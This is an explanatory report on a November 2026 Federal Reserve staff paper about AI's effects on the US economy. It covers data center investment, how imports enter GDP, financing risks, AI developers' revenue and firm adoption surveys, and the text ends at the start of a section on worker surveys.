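# The Federal Reserve Board's November 2026 Review of Evidence on AI and the US Economy

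## The paper, its authors and its main findings

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), by Nick Carollo, Leland D. Crane, Daniel Garcia Molina and Joseph Nichols, is a 21-page review of the evidence on how artificial intelligence has affected the American economy so far. The authors are economists at the Federal Reserve Board in Washington, the governing body of the US central bank, and the Board published it on November 12, 2026. The authors find a surge of spending on data centers, fast but mostly shallow adoption of AI, higher prices for the things data centers need, and effects on employment and productivity that still look small. This account is based on the paper's abstract, introduction and opening pages, and takes details of the later sections from a Chinese news summary, 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026).

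### A staff paper and its disclaimer

The paper is number 74 of 2026 in the Federal Reserve Board's *Finance and Economics Discussion Series*, which has carried working papers by Board staff, known as FEDS papers, since 1987. On the title page, the Board describes them as preliminary material circulated to stimulate "discussion and critical comment". It attributes the analysis and conclusions to the authors alone, without implying that other research staff or the Board of Governors agree. The Board also asks anyone who wants to cite the series to clear it with the authors first, to protect the papers' tentative character. Carollo and colleagues thank ten Board colleagues by name for comments, which does not imply that those colleagues endorse the paper.

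This matters because commentators readily shorten "a paper by four Fed economists" to "the Fed". Pethokoukis (2026) did so in the headline of *What the Federal Reserve Is Saying*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Pethokoukis reports the paper's conclusion on productivity correctly, but the headline attributes it to the Fed instead of the four economists. A committee of policymakers sets the Fed's interest rates, and a staff paper does not bind its members or show how they will vote.

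People in the Federal Reserve System also differ in what they emphasize. Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, spoke of "green shoots" of productivity growth but asked for more evidence that the gains would last, according to Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026). In an earlier FEDS paper, Martin Neil Baily, David Byrne, Aidan Kane and Paul Soto looked further ahead. Their central forecast was that generative AI would make a noteworthy contribution to labor productivity, within a wide range of possible outcomes, Fortune (2025) reported. Carollo and colleagues draw on that work and do not dispute it, but they ask a different question.

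### The question and its limits

The authors examine how AI has affected the US economy so far. They focus on generative AI, which produces text, code, images or other content, because it is largely responsible for the recent attention to AI. They suspect that AI is a general purpose technology, one that spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further innovations, and they think it is likely to have large and lasting effects on productivity.

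But they place those later effects outside the paper's scope, including shifts in demand for particular kinds of workers, changes in the mix of tasks within jobs, changes in the total demand for labor, and lower inflation if higher productivity cuts firms' costs. The paper does include some forward-looking material. The authors expect data center investment to step up again, and their sections on employment and productivity cover the literature on anticipated effects as well as observed ones. 金融界 also reports an investment projection running to the end of 2027. A reader can fairly treat the paper as a review of the present with some short-range forecasting. Its omission of the 2030s does not imply a prediction that little will happen then.

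### The economic and technical terms

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the value of everything a country produces for final use in a given period. One standard way to compute it is to add up household consumption (C), investment (I), government purchases (G) and exports (X), and then subtract imports (M):

GDP = C + I + G + X − M

Imports matter a lot in this subject because they are subtracted from GDP. If an American company buys $100 million of servers from abroad, investment and imports both rise by $100 million, and GDP does not change. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) examines how the AI boom as a whole enters the US national accounts and describes the role of data centers as crucial.

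Gross output is the total sales value of what an industry produces. It is larger than GDP because it includes the inputs the industry bought from others. If an AI developer had $10 billion of sales and paid $6 billion to rent computers, its gross output would be $10 billion, but its value added, the part that counts toward GDP, would be $4 billion. Carollo and colleagues measure the size of AI developers against gross output, so their figure doesn't show those companies' share of GDP.

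Labor productivity is output per hour worked. Its growth rate is roughly the growth rate of output minus that of hours, so if output rises 3 percent and hours rise 1 percent, productivity grows by about 2 percent. The cause can't be determined from this calculation. It could be new software, better machinery, or workers moving into industries with higher output per hour.

Inflation is the rate at which prices in general rise, and headline inflation is the rise in the overall consumer price index, including food and energy. One product's price can rise sharply without much effect on headline inflation. For example, a 10 percent price increase in a category that makes up 1 percent of consumer spending adds about a tenth of a percentage point.

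The leading generative systems are large language models, which learn statistical patterns from large amounts of text. The companies that build them, called AI labs in the paper and AI developers here, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX/xAI. They run their own computers or rent them from hyperscalers, very large cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. They use these computers for research, training and inference. Research consists largely of small experimental runs that test new methods. Developers then use the successful methods in training, the process of fitting a new model, which can occupy tens of thousands of linked processors for a single leading system. Inference is running the finished model to answer users.

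AI developers pay for research and training before a new model earns any revenue, while the cost of inference rises with use. Spending on computers can therefore be high even when the rest of the economy uses little AI. Carollo and colleagues attribute the data center boom to both current and expected future demand.

### The findings

The main conclusions are these:

- Investment in data centers has climbed sharply, both in the buildings and in the chips and other equipment inside them.
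- Consumers and firms are taking up AI rapidly, though most firms use it lightly or not at all. AI developers have grown fast enough to account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's gross output.
- Prices have climbed for direct inputs to data centers, such as memory chips. Software has become dearer too, perhaps partly because of added AI features, and the authors judge the combined effect large enough to raise headline inflation.
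- Effects on employment appear small and somewhat mixed. There is evidence of some effect on workers early in their careers and on a few narrow occupations.
- AI's effect on economy-wide productivity growth also appears small. That growth has picked up in recent years, but the authors think the pickup likely reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI.

Investment, adoption and prices are much easier to assess than AI's effects on employment or productivity, because economists can measure them directly, if imperfectly. To assess the effects on employment or productivity, they have to estimate what would have happened without AI. The authors call these effects "harder to discern", especially in the aggregate. The finding that they are "small so far" therefore partly reflects the limits of what anyone could have detected. A moderate effect that is only a few years old and spread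 unevenly across industries might look much the same in the national figures as a very small one.

### How current the evidence is

The authors completed most of the analysis in June 2026, five months before the paper appeared, according to the note of thanks on its first page. Their remark that only three and a half years have passed since the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 also points to mid-2026. Much of the underlying data is older. According to 金融界, the price figures run to March 2026, the list of announced data center projects to May, and the surveys of workers to early 2026.

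The authors were nonetheless still revising the text in September or later, because the third footnote refers to an announcement made that month. One of the footnote's examples of AI speeding up research is the "recent apparent resolution" of the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each, is whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down, with speeds growing without bound in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), dated September 8, announced that an internal system had proved that this can happen in a fluid under a smooth external force. The footnote cites OpenAI and the institute, most likely for the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) of September 11.

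A late footnote updates the paper's account of what AI can do, but the dated figures around it still come from the spring of 2026, such as the March polling on how many consumers use open-source models. Where "so far" appears in the paper's discussion of employment or productivity, the safest reading is "up to about the spring of 2026".

The Navier–Stokes result shows how quickly AI capability can advance between an economist's data cut-off and publication. It does not itself show that those economic findings were wrong, because no firm in the authors' data could have been using the model involved. OpenAI had been training that model since August 28, described it as significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra, and ran on the order of 10,000 copies at once in the group that found the proof.

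Some of the findings will date faster than others. Adoption rates and chip prices can change substantially in two quarters. The claim that productivity picked up before generative AI spread concerns earlier years, so a few more months of data would change it little. The greater risk to that claim is that statistical agencies revise their past figures. The economist Alex Imas, who keeps a running review of this evidence, at first saw no trace of AI in the aggregate numbers. Imas changed that reading in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* in March 2026, after a large upward revision, and now sees signs of AI gains.

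### Economy-wide evidence and task-level evidence

Carollo and colleagues judge AI mostly by national totals, while much other research covers individual tasks or firms. A typical task-level study gives some people an AI tool for a defined piece of work, such as writing a document or code, and compares their speed and quality with those of people who work without it. Firm-level studies use company records or survey managers. Results from these smaller-scale studies often seem to conflict with the national figures, but they are usually compatible.

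Part of the gap arises because AI users' gains are averaged over all workers. If a tenth of workers, about the share who use AI daily at work according to 金融界, do their jobs in 5 percent less time, total hours for the same output fall by 0.1 × 0.05, or half a percent. Labor productivity then rises by about half a percent. Spread over two years, that is a quarter of a percentage point a year, which ordinary swings in productivity growth would easily hide. This calculation assumes that people put the saved time to use. Estimates of AI's benefits based on time savings often make the same assumption, according to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*.

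A firm that adopts AI has to train staff and reorganize work before it benefits. During that phase, its measured productivity can fall even though the technology is sound. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, illustrates this pattern with a J-shaped curve.

It is also hard to tell how much AI contributes to national productivity growth, because the national economy has no comparison group, as a controlled experiment does. Industry data offer a partial substitute. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026), a Kansas City Fed study, found that productivity grew faster in industries with higher AI adoption. But adoption explained little of the shift in national productivity growth, because a small set of industries accounted for most of the gains.

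Small-scale studies also miss some of what happens inside firms. In testimony to the US Senate in June 2026, Rinehart (2026) argued that gains on single tasks do not automatically become measurable gains in productivity or wages, because complementary investments matter enormously and the quality of work can stagnate or worsen when people rely on AI for tasks beyond its abilities. A survey of American executives by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, found positive productivity effects, but the measured gains lagged behind the ones executives perceived. The gains seemed to come less through cost cutting and mainly through innovation and demand, which an experiment timing workers on a fixed task would largely miss.

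AI also affects the economy in ways that don't depend on using it for tasks. A company that doesn't use AI still pays more for memory chips when data center builders bid up the price. Households spend more when enthusiasm about AI raises the value of their shares. The Minneapolis Fed also counts investment among these effects, and concludes that AI is moderately heating up the economy and that the productivity gains are still to come.

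Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, estimated the size of several of these channels with FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy. In the simulation, the data center buildout on its own raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because most of the equipment is imported. Adding the stock market boom increased the GDP effect to about 0.6 percent and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage point. Interest rates rose in response, which held back housing and other investment that depends on borrowing. Furman stresses that these results come from one model. They also leave out any productivity gain from AI, which Furman believes is beginning to appear but is still small and open to dispute.

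## Investment in data centers

A data center is a building that houses computers and their power, cooling and network equipment. Companies have built them for decades to store files and host websites, but AI work packs far more computing into the same space. A rack of conventional servers often draws 5 to 10 kilowatts. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh 2026), a paper for a Brookings Institution conference, reports that a rack of current AI machines can draw well over 100 kilowatts and increasingly needs liquid piped to the chips to cool them. Many older buildings would need extensive refitting to take such machines, which helps explain why so much of the boom is new construction.

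### Why AI developers need so much computing

Research is the most open-ended of the three uses of computing capacity. Carollo and colleagues describe developers trying out new data and algorithms to find models that are more capable, cheaper to train or cheaper to run for customers.

How developers use their computers matters for judging whether companies are building too many data centers. Customers' payments can cover the cost of inference as it happens. The return on research and training depends on a future model, and a developer that lost its investors' support could cut both quickly.

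The bet has succeeded technically so far. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues (2026) that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year. They also cite evidence from METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, that new models can complete longer and longer software tasks. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would take to do a task that the model would complete half the time. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a July note by Federal Reserve Board staff on public indicators of AI's economic effects (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), reports that this horizon was doubling every several months in mid-2026. The note cautions that the horizon shows what is technically feasible, mainly in software engineering and machine learning, and not whether using a model for the task is worth the cost.

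Cost has fallen even faster than the algorithmic estimate suggests. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Epoch AI (2026) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues' threefold estimate covers only better algorithms, while the cost of a benchmark result also falls when chips do more per dollar or sellers accept thinner margins. Dividing 13 by 3 would leave a factor of about four for everything else, but this is only a rough guide because progress varies so much from task to task. In one of Epoch AI's examples, the cost of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question to four hundredths of a cent in under 18 months, a 750-fold drop that is far steeper than the average.

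Such savings reduce the need for data centers only if use grows more slowly than efficiency. If each task needs a third of the computing it needed a year ago, but customers run six times as many tasks, total computing still doubles. Longer tasks also increase demand, since a model that works for hours on one request uses far more computing than one that answers a question.

### What a data center costs and who owns it

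Van Nieuwerburgh calculates the cost of a representative AI campus that draws 200 megawatts, about as much electricity as 170,000 average American households use. About 167 megawatts reach the computers, enough to run roughly 1,170 racks of Nvidia's GB300 machines, and the rest goes to cooling and other overheads. The campus costs about $8.2 billion, made up of $5.6 billion for computing equipment (over two-thirds of the total), $2.2 billion for the building, and $0.4 billion for extra power infrastructure. A one-gigawatt campus costs about $41 billion.

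The hyperscalers that rent computers to AI developers increasingly lease their data centers. Typically, a data center developer or investment fund sets up a separate company to own one site. That company borrows from banks, bond investors or private credit funds (investment funds that lend directly to companies), builds the center, signs a long lease with a hyperscaler, and repays the debt from the rent. Lenders accept the deal because the hyperscaler has a strong credit rating, which also indirectly benefits younger AI developers that rent its computers. Van Nieuwerburgh finds that the same approach is starting to spread from the buildings to the graphics processing units (GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel) inside them.

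### Which statistics record the spending

No official series measures AI investment as such. The Census Bureau publishes monthly figures on construction, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles GDP, publishes quarterly figures on equipment, software and power facilities. As Downing (2026), in *Spending on U.S. data center buildings hits record $85 billion annual pace*, points out, the Census figure for data centers leaves out the servers and racks inside. Soto and colleagues go through the other series and their drawbacks:

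| Component | Official series | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Census Bureau: private construction of data centers | Leaves out the computers, which are most of the cost |
| Servers and related equipment | BEA: computers and peripheral equipment | Includes ordinary office computers |
| Networking equipment | BEA: communication equipment | Includes mobile phone and broadcasting equipment |
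| Software | BEA: software investment | Includes software unrelated to AI |
| Power | BEA: power facilities | Includes electrical works for factories and utilities |

Owners build a data center before they fill it with equipment, so construction is an early sign of how much computing they expect to need. To estimate how much equipment spending is due to AI, researchers often extend the trend from before 2023 and attribute everything above it to AI. This worked well at first, but it gets less reliable each year as other changes also push spending away from the old trend.

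The large technology companies' own reports of capital expenditure are more timely, but they can overstate or understate investment in data centers. Amazon spends the most, but much of that goes to warehouses and deliveries. At the end of 2025, servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of its property and equipment by gross value. Leasing can make the figures too low, because when a hyperscaler rents a data center instead of building it, the cost may not appear in its capital expenditure.

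### The latest figures

Spending on data center construction reached an annual rate of $105.2 billion in October 2026, up 93.9 percent from a year earlier, according to *Data center boom stays red-hot* (Peck, 2026). That rate is October's seasonally adjusted spending, about $8.8 billion, multiplied by twelve. It rose for the eleventh month in a row and passed $100 billion for the first time. In January 2014 it was $1.6 billion. Anirban Basu, chief economist of the trade association Associated Builders and Contractors, noted that spending had risen by at least 8 percent in each of the last five months, which compounds to at least 47 percent.

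The Census Bureau estimated that total construction spending in September was $2,186.1 billion at an annual rate, down 2.7 percent from a year earlier. Data centers are only about 5 percent of that total, but they now make up more than two-thirds of private office construction, where the bureau counts them, up from 11 percent before the pandemic.

Much more is spent on the equipment. Furman estimates that data center construction, computers and communications equipment together total about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP, a larger share than the telecom and fiber buildout reached in the late 1990s. In the third quarter of 2026, investment in information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent and investment in software at 9.6 percent, according to the first official estimate (Wiseman 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*).

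A small group of companies does most of the spending. Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet together spent about $97 billion on capital projects in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh gives a projection of more than $800 billion for 2026, which would exceed their combined cash flow from operations for the first time. This projection is not directly comparable with Furman's $840 billion because the companies also build abroad and spend on things other than AI, while Furman's national figure includes office computers bought by every kind of business. In *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?*, Kalyani and Li (2026) classified what executives said about AI on quarterly earnings calls and found that all of the growth in publicly traded firms' capital and research spending in 2025 came from the largest firms that were positive about AI.

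Other kinds of investment have weakened. Furman calculates that private investment excluding computers, communications equipment and data centers fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, argues that AI is crowding out other projects, mostly by competing for construction workers and chips and less by raising interest rates. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) argues that weak housing investment has for now offset the upward pressure that data centers put on rates.

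Data center construction could plausibly crowd out other construction by competing for builders and electricians, who can only work on one site at a time. But spending on traditional offices peaked in February 2020, years before the AI boom, so at least the early part of the decline in office spending has other causes.

### How the spending enters GDP

Suppose a company builds a data center for $40 billion, an invented figure, and imports $25 billion of the equipment. Statisticians record the full $40 billion as investment. They also record $25 billion of imports, which they subtract:

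Change in GDP = 40 − 25 = 15 billion dollars

The $15 billion is what people and firms in the United States produced: the building, the electrical work, the installation and any American-made equipment. Subtracting the imported servers only removes foreign production that the investment figure had already included. It doesn't mean that the imports made the country poorer.

This split is close to what published cost estimates imply. Furman assumes imports account for about 90 percent of computers, 80 percent of communications equipment, and 10 percent of construction. Applying the 90 and 10 percent shares to Van Nieuwerburgh's 200-megawatt campus gives about $5.3 billion of imports out of $8.2 billion in costs, or 65 percent, compared with 62.5 percent in the example.

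GDP growth depends on the change in spending from one period to the next. If the company in the example built one such data center every year, GDP would be $15 billion higher each year than without them, but growth would be higher only in the first year. Investment has to keep rising to keep adding to growth.

The timing of imports and investment can also be misleading. If a company imports servers in September and installs them in December, the imports reduce third-quarter GDP, but a matching increase in inventories offsets them in the same quarter. The servers move from inventories to equipment investment only later.

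Once the center is running, its contribution no longer depends on where the equipment came from. Sales of AI services to American households count as consumption, and sales to foreign customers count as exports. Carpinelli and colleagues stress that worldwide demand for data centers' services is growing fast, so some of today's server imports may lead to service exports later.

### Estimates of the contribution to growth

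Published estimates of how much AI investment adds to US growth range from more than a percentage point to about zero, mostly because of disagreement about what to count.

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, estimated that AI-related investment contributed about 1.3 percentage points to recent US growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). This figure probably does not subtract imports, and a rough calculation supports that reading. Computers and communications equipment are about 2.2 percent of GDP on Furman's figures. If spending on them grows 37 percent a year, that alone contributes about 0.8 percentage points before subtracting imports, and software, research and construction would add more.

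*Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, cites an estimate by analysts at the firm Эйлер that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off third-quarter US GDP growth. Kommersant concludes that AI investment is holding the American economy back. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the estimate only subtracts the imports, while GDP also includes the same equipment as investment or inventories. The report usefully attributes the size of the import surge to companies hurrying to bring equipment in before a 15 percent tariff on polysilicon products took effect on December 4.

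In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn finds that investment in computers and software added about as much to third-quarter growth as imports of computers, parts and semiconductors subtracted. The comparison is incomplete because Chinn's categories don't separate out the construction of data centers and power stations, which is mostly domestic. And if companies stockpiled imported chips ahead of the tariff, part of the offsetting entry went to inventories, which Chinn does not count as AI.

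Soto and colleagues set out their method in full. To find a component's contribution to growth, they take its share of GDP in the previous quarter, s, and its growth during the quarter after inflation, g, and multiply by four to express the result as an annual rate:

Contribution ≈ s × 4 × g

A component that makes up 2 percent of GDP and grows 5 percent in a quarter contributes about 0.4 percentage point (0.02 × 4 × 5) to annualized GDP growth. The full formula adds a small correction for compounding. The calculation covers software, data centers, power facilities, and computers and peripherals, and then adjusts for trade in computers and parts.

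The trade adjustment is the hardest step, because some imported computers go to households and have nothing to do with data centers. Soto and colleagues deal with this by scaling the trade figures down by the weight

w = capital goods ÷ (capital goods + consumer goods)

which they calculate from imports or exports as a whole. If the country imported $120 billion of capital goods and $80 billion of consumer goods, w would be 0.6, and they would subtract only 60 percent of the computer imports' effect. When most imported computers are servers, that weight is probably too low, and the net contribution looks larger than it is. On this method, the AI-related categories contributed meaningfully to growth from 2025 through the first quarter of 2026, but the net amount varied widely from quarter to quarter.

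Estimates of AI investment also depend on which categories of spending they include. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) describes how economists at the St. Louis Fed include research and development alongside information processing equipment, software and data center construction. A wider list usually gives a higher number and includes more spending that would have happened without AI.

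Revisions to the GDP data make AI's contribution to growth harder to judge. The government first reported third-quarter growth of 3.4 percent. At the time, James Hamilton's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), published in Econbrowser, called the net contribution of AI investment modest because so much of it was imported. Four weeks later, BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised the figure to 4.3 percent, mainly because investment and consumer spending had been stronger than first estimated. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) attributes part of the revision to the AI buildout, but Chinn found that AI-related imports had also gone up in the revised data. The net estimates better measure what the boom has added to American output, and they indicate a small positive contribution.

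### Furman's simulation

All of these estimates divide up growth that has already happened. Estimating how the economy would have developed without the boom requires a model, and Furman uses FRB/US. Federal Reserve staff have used it for forecasting since 1996, and its 284 equations cover households, businesses, government, trade and financial markets. Furman treats spending on computers, communications equipment and data center construction above its 2015–2022 trend as a shock in the model. This extra spending began in mid-2024 and reached 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026.

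Furman's results depend mostly on three assumptions. The first is that 75 percent of the extra spending goes to imports. The second is that the Federal Reserve gradually raises interest rates in response to inflation and to output above the economy's normal capacity. The third is that people in the model form expectations from past patterns in the data, so they don't spend more today in anticipation of AI's effects.

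By the third quarter of 2026, the buildout on its own had lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.1 percentage point and raised GDP by about 0.3 percent. The extra spending equaled 1.3 percent of GDP, but about 1 percent of GDP went abroad, which left roughly 0.3 percent for American producers. Because the total rise in GDP is close to this direct effect, other forces in the model, such as higher interest rates, seem to have largely offset the further spending by those producers and their workers. Spread over a little more than two years, the rise adds less than 0.15 percentage point to annual growth, about a tenth of Slok's figure.

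The result is sensitive to the import share. Furman thinks the trade data point to a share above 75 percent, and at 85 percent the direct effect would shrink from 0.3 to about 0.2 percent of GDP.

Furman also runs the model forward to the end of 2028, and the effects are still modest for one of the largest investment booms in peacetime American history. If the extra spending stays at 1.6 percent of GDP, the level it is on course to reach by the end of 2026, GDP would be about 0.45 percent higher than without the buildout and unemployment 0.25 percentage point lower. If the extra spending grows by another 0.5 percent of GDP every year, GDP would be about 0.7 percent higher and unemployment 0.35 point lower.

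### Whether demand justifies the spending

Carollo and colleagues describe demand for some data center inputs as running ahead of production capacity, which builders can cite to support their investment. Hyperscalers have signed long leases, a commitment that companies with other uses for their money do not make lightly. Revenue from AI services is growing fast, models can take on longer tasks, and each result costs less to produce. Kalyani and Li expect executives' optimism to keep supporting investment.

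Most of this evidence is about the companies building data centers. A shortage of memory chips shows that they want to fill the centers, but it would also occur if they were all overestimating demand from customers. Executives' optimism has the same weakness, since they are the ones doing the spending. A better test is whether households and firms will pay enough for AI services to cover the cost of the computers. Even if they do, individual investors could lose money, because a data center full of 2026 chips will have to compete with centers whose newer chips do the same work for much less.

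Total investment depends on how long the boom lasts. In the September draft of the Brookings paper, Van Nieuwerburgh estimated that the US would complete 183 gigawatts of data centers by 2032 and invest $10.3 trillion in total from 2025 to 2032. That would average 3.6 percent of GDP a year, a larger share than canals, railroads, electrification, highways or telecom networks took in their day. A later version lowered the total to nearly $9 trillion and the average to 3.2 percent.

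In *The 3 Percent Data Center Scenario Is Not a Forecast*, the economist Shane Greenstein (2026) objects to treating either version as a prediction, because the figures come from a scenario based on planned and existing projects. A forecast would have to allow for bottlenecks, prices, politics and competitors' reactions, and attach probabilities to different outcomes. Greenstein finds about half the 3.2 percent plausible. That is 1.6 percent of GDP, the same as the above-trend spending that Furman expects by the end of 2026, so Greenstein's version amounts roughly to the present pace continuing for years. The two measures don't cover exactly the same things, but the comparison suggests that the boom could level off without collapsing.

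### Financing, power, local opposition and share prices

Data center spending is set to exceed the hyperscalers' cash flow, so more of it now depends on borrowed money. Van Nieuwerburgh is mainly concerned that when a separate company owns the data center, the hyperscaler's own debt can look low even though the data center has a lot of debt. The lenders then rely on a few tenants and on the data center keeping some value after the lease ends. Several layers of leases, guarantees and loans may depend on the same few companies, and outsiders can't easily see how large the combined losses would be if demand fell short of expectations. Low reported debt at the largest technology companies is therefore weak evidence that the financing is safe, though this does not make a crisis likely.

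Electricity supply limits how quickly data centers can be built. A 200-megawatt campus needs its own substations and high-voltage connections, and Van Nieuwerburgh considers access to power and suitable sites to be as important to the expansion as advances in models and chips. Delays are expensive because a finished building without power earns nothing while its owners keep paying interest. But slow grid connections also restrain overbuilding.

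Local resistance has also become a serious obstacle. *Data Centers* (Collyns, 2026) describes an investment surge that lifts the economy while provoking heated opposition. In November 2026, voters sided against data centers in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures across 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Basu expects approved projects to keep construction growing for the next few quarters, so the votes matter more for projects that would start in 2027 or later.

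The stock market is the fastest-moving risk. Furman calculates that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT's launch, and Baker argues that richer households have been spending out of such gains. Share prices have since fallen. An index of chip makers' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Lower share prices make households more cautious and make it more expensive for companies to raise money for new data centers.

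If the buildout ended and the AI stock gains disappeared at the same time, growth in Furman's simulation would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter point lower in the second, well short of a recession. Falling imports would soften the decline, just as rising imports muted the boom, because much of the lost spending would have gone to foreign suppliers. But a bust in the model is mostly the boom in reverse. Widespread defaults on data center debt, which have no equivalent in a boom, could make the downturn worse than simulated.

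## Revenue of AI developers and use of AI by firms and households

Data centers recover their costs only if customers buy the AI services they run. Two measures of that demand are AI developers' sales and surveys of firms and workers. Sales have multiplied since 2025, while the share of businesses and workers using AI has risen much more slowly.

### Developers' sales and the software industry

Carollo and colleagues find that AI developers now make up a noticeable fraction of the software industry's gross output. Because gross output includes purchased inputs, it can count the same spending twice. If a developer sells $100 of AI services and buys $60 of computing from a cloud company, its value added is $40, and the $60 also appears in the cloud company's sales. Together, the two companies record $160 of gross output, although the developer's customers spent only $100.

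The same double counting can happen within the software industry. If a software company buys the $100 of AI services and builds them into a $150 product, the industry's gross output rises by $250, but the final buyers pay only $150. Developers' share of gross output can therefore rise partly because other software companies resell their models.

A developer's value added, which is its contribution to GDP, also depends on whether it owns its computers. If the developer in the example had the same sales but ran its own data center and bought only $15 of electricity and other supplies, its value added would be $85 instead of $40. This is because national accountants subtract computer rental as a purchased input but don't subtract the wear on a company's own machines.

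Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing covered by Fortune in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Revenue grew about 47 percent from the second quarter, after growing about 144 percent the quarter before. Those rates imply first-quarter revenue of about $4.7 billion. The first quarter was the latest complete one when Carollo and colleagues finished most of their analysis in June. Anthropic's quarterly revenue has more than tripled since then, so AI developers' share of software output is probably larger now than the paper suggests.

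Anthropic still had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Those contracts correspond to the $60 in the example, and they make its value added much smaller than its sales. At the third-quarter pace, its sales would reach $68 billion a year, only about 0.2 percent of US GDP.

AI sales are harder to isolate at Google DeepMind and Meta because their AI work is part of a much larger business. Some evidence on competition comes from Ramp, a provider of corporate cards and expense software, which tracks how many of its business customers pay each AI company. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's share of these businesses rose through most of 2025 and then leveled off. Anthropic's share climbed sharply in early 2026, and more of the businesses now pay Anthropic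 than any other provider Ramp tracks. Anthropic is therefore probably growing faster than AI developers as a group.

### Surveys of AI adoption

Carollo and colleagues also conclude that adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Published adoption rates range from a quarter of firms to nearly nine in ten, so testing this conclusion requires checking what each survey counts.

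Four surveys matter most here. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares three American ones: the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the Real-Time Population Survey and the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty. The fourth covers executives in four countries and comes from Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*. In the table below, the Census result comes from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's running table of the bureau's data, and the figure for workers from Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*

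| Survey | Who answers | Weighting | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | US businesses with employees, except farms | Each firm counts equally | 25.0% of firms used AI in the two weeks to November 1, 2026 |
| Real-Time Population Survey | US adults aged 18 to 64 | To match the population and workforce | 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026 |
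| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Senior executives at US firms | By number of employees | 78% in November 2025 |
| Firm Data on AI | Senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | By number of employees, except in Australia | 69% between November 2025 and January 2026 |

#### The Census Bureau's survey

The Census Bureau divides a sample of about 1.2 million businesses into six panels and surveys a different panel every two weeks, returning to each after 12 weeks. About one in ten businesses responded in the winter of 2025–26, according to Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. The roughly 117,000 responses are enough to make random error small, but the results could still be biased because businesses that respond may use AI differently from those that don't.

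The bureau has changed its question twice. From September 2023, it asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" "in the last two weeks". In November 2025, it replaced "in producing goods or services" with "in any of its business functions". Since October 19, 2026, it has asked about the use of "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) traces that latest change to an executive order.

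After the 2025 change in wording, the measured rate rose from 10 percent in September 2025 to 17.3 percent in November. The think tank EIG points out that the old question left out uses such as writing marketing material, organizing tax information and brainstorming new products. A chart that joins the two series will show a jump of nearly three-quarters that comes mostly from the wording. The switch to "Super Intelligence" had no such effect. The rate was 24.6 percent in the last survey before it, then 24.2 and 25.0 percent in the next two.

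Adoption has grown fast under both earlier wordings of the question. Under the narrow wording, it started at 3.7 percent in September 2023, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026), and nearly tripled in two years. Under the broader wording, it rose by about two-fifths in less than 11 months, from 17.3 to 24.6 percent. Businesses had expected slightly less: in surveys from December 2025 to early May 2026, 20 to 23 percent thought they would be using AI within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

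#### The survey of workers and households

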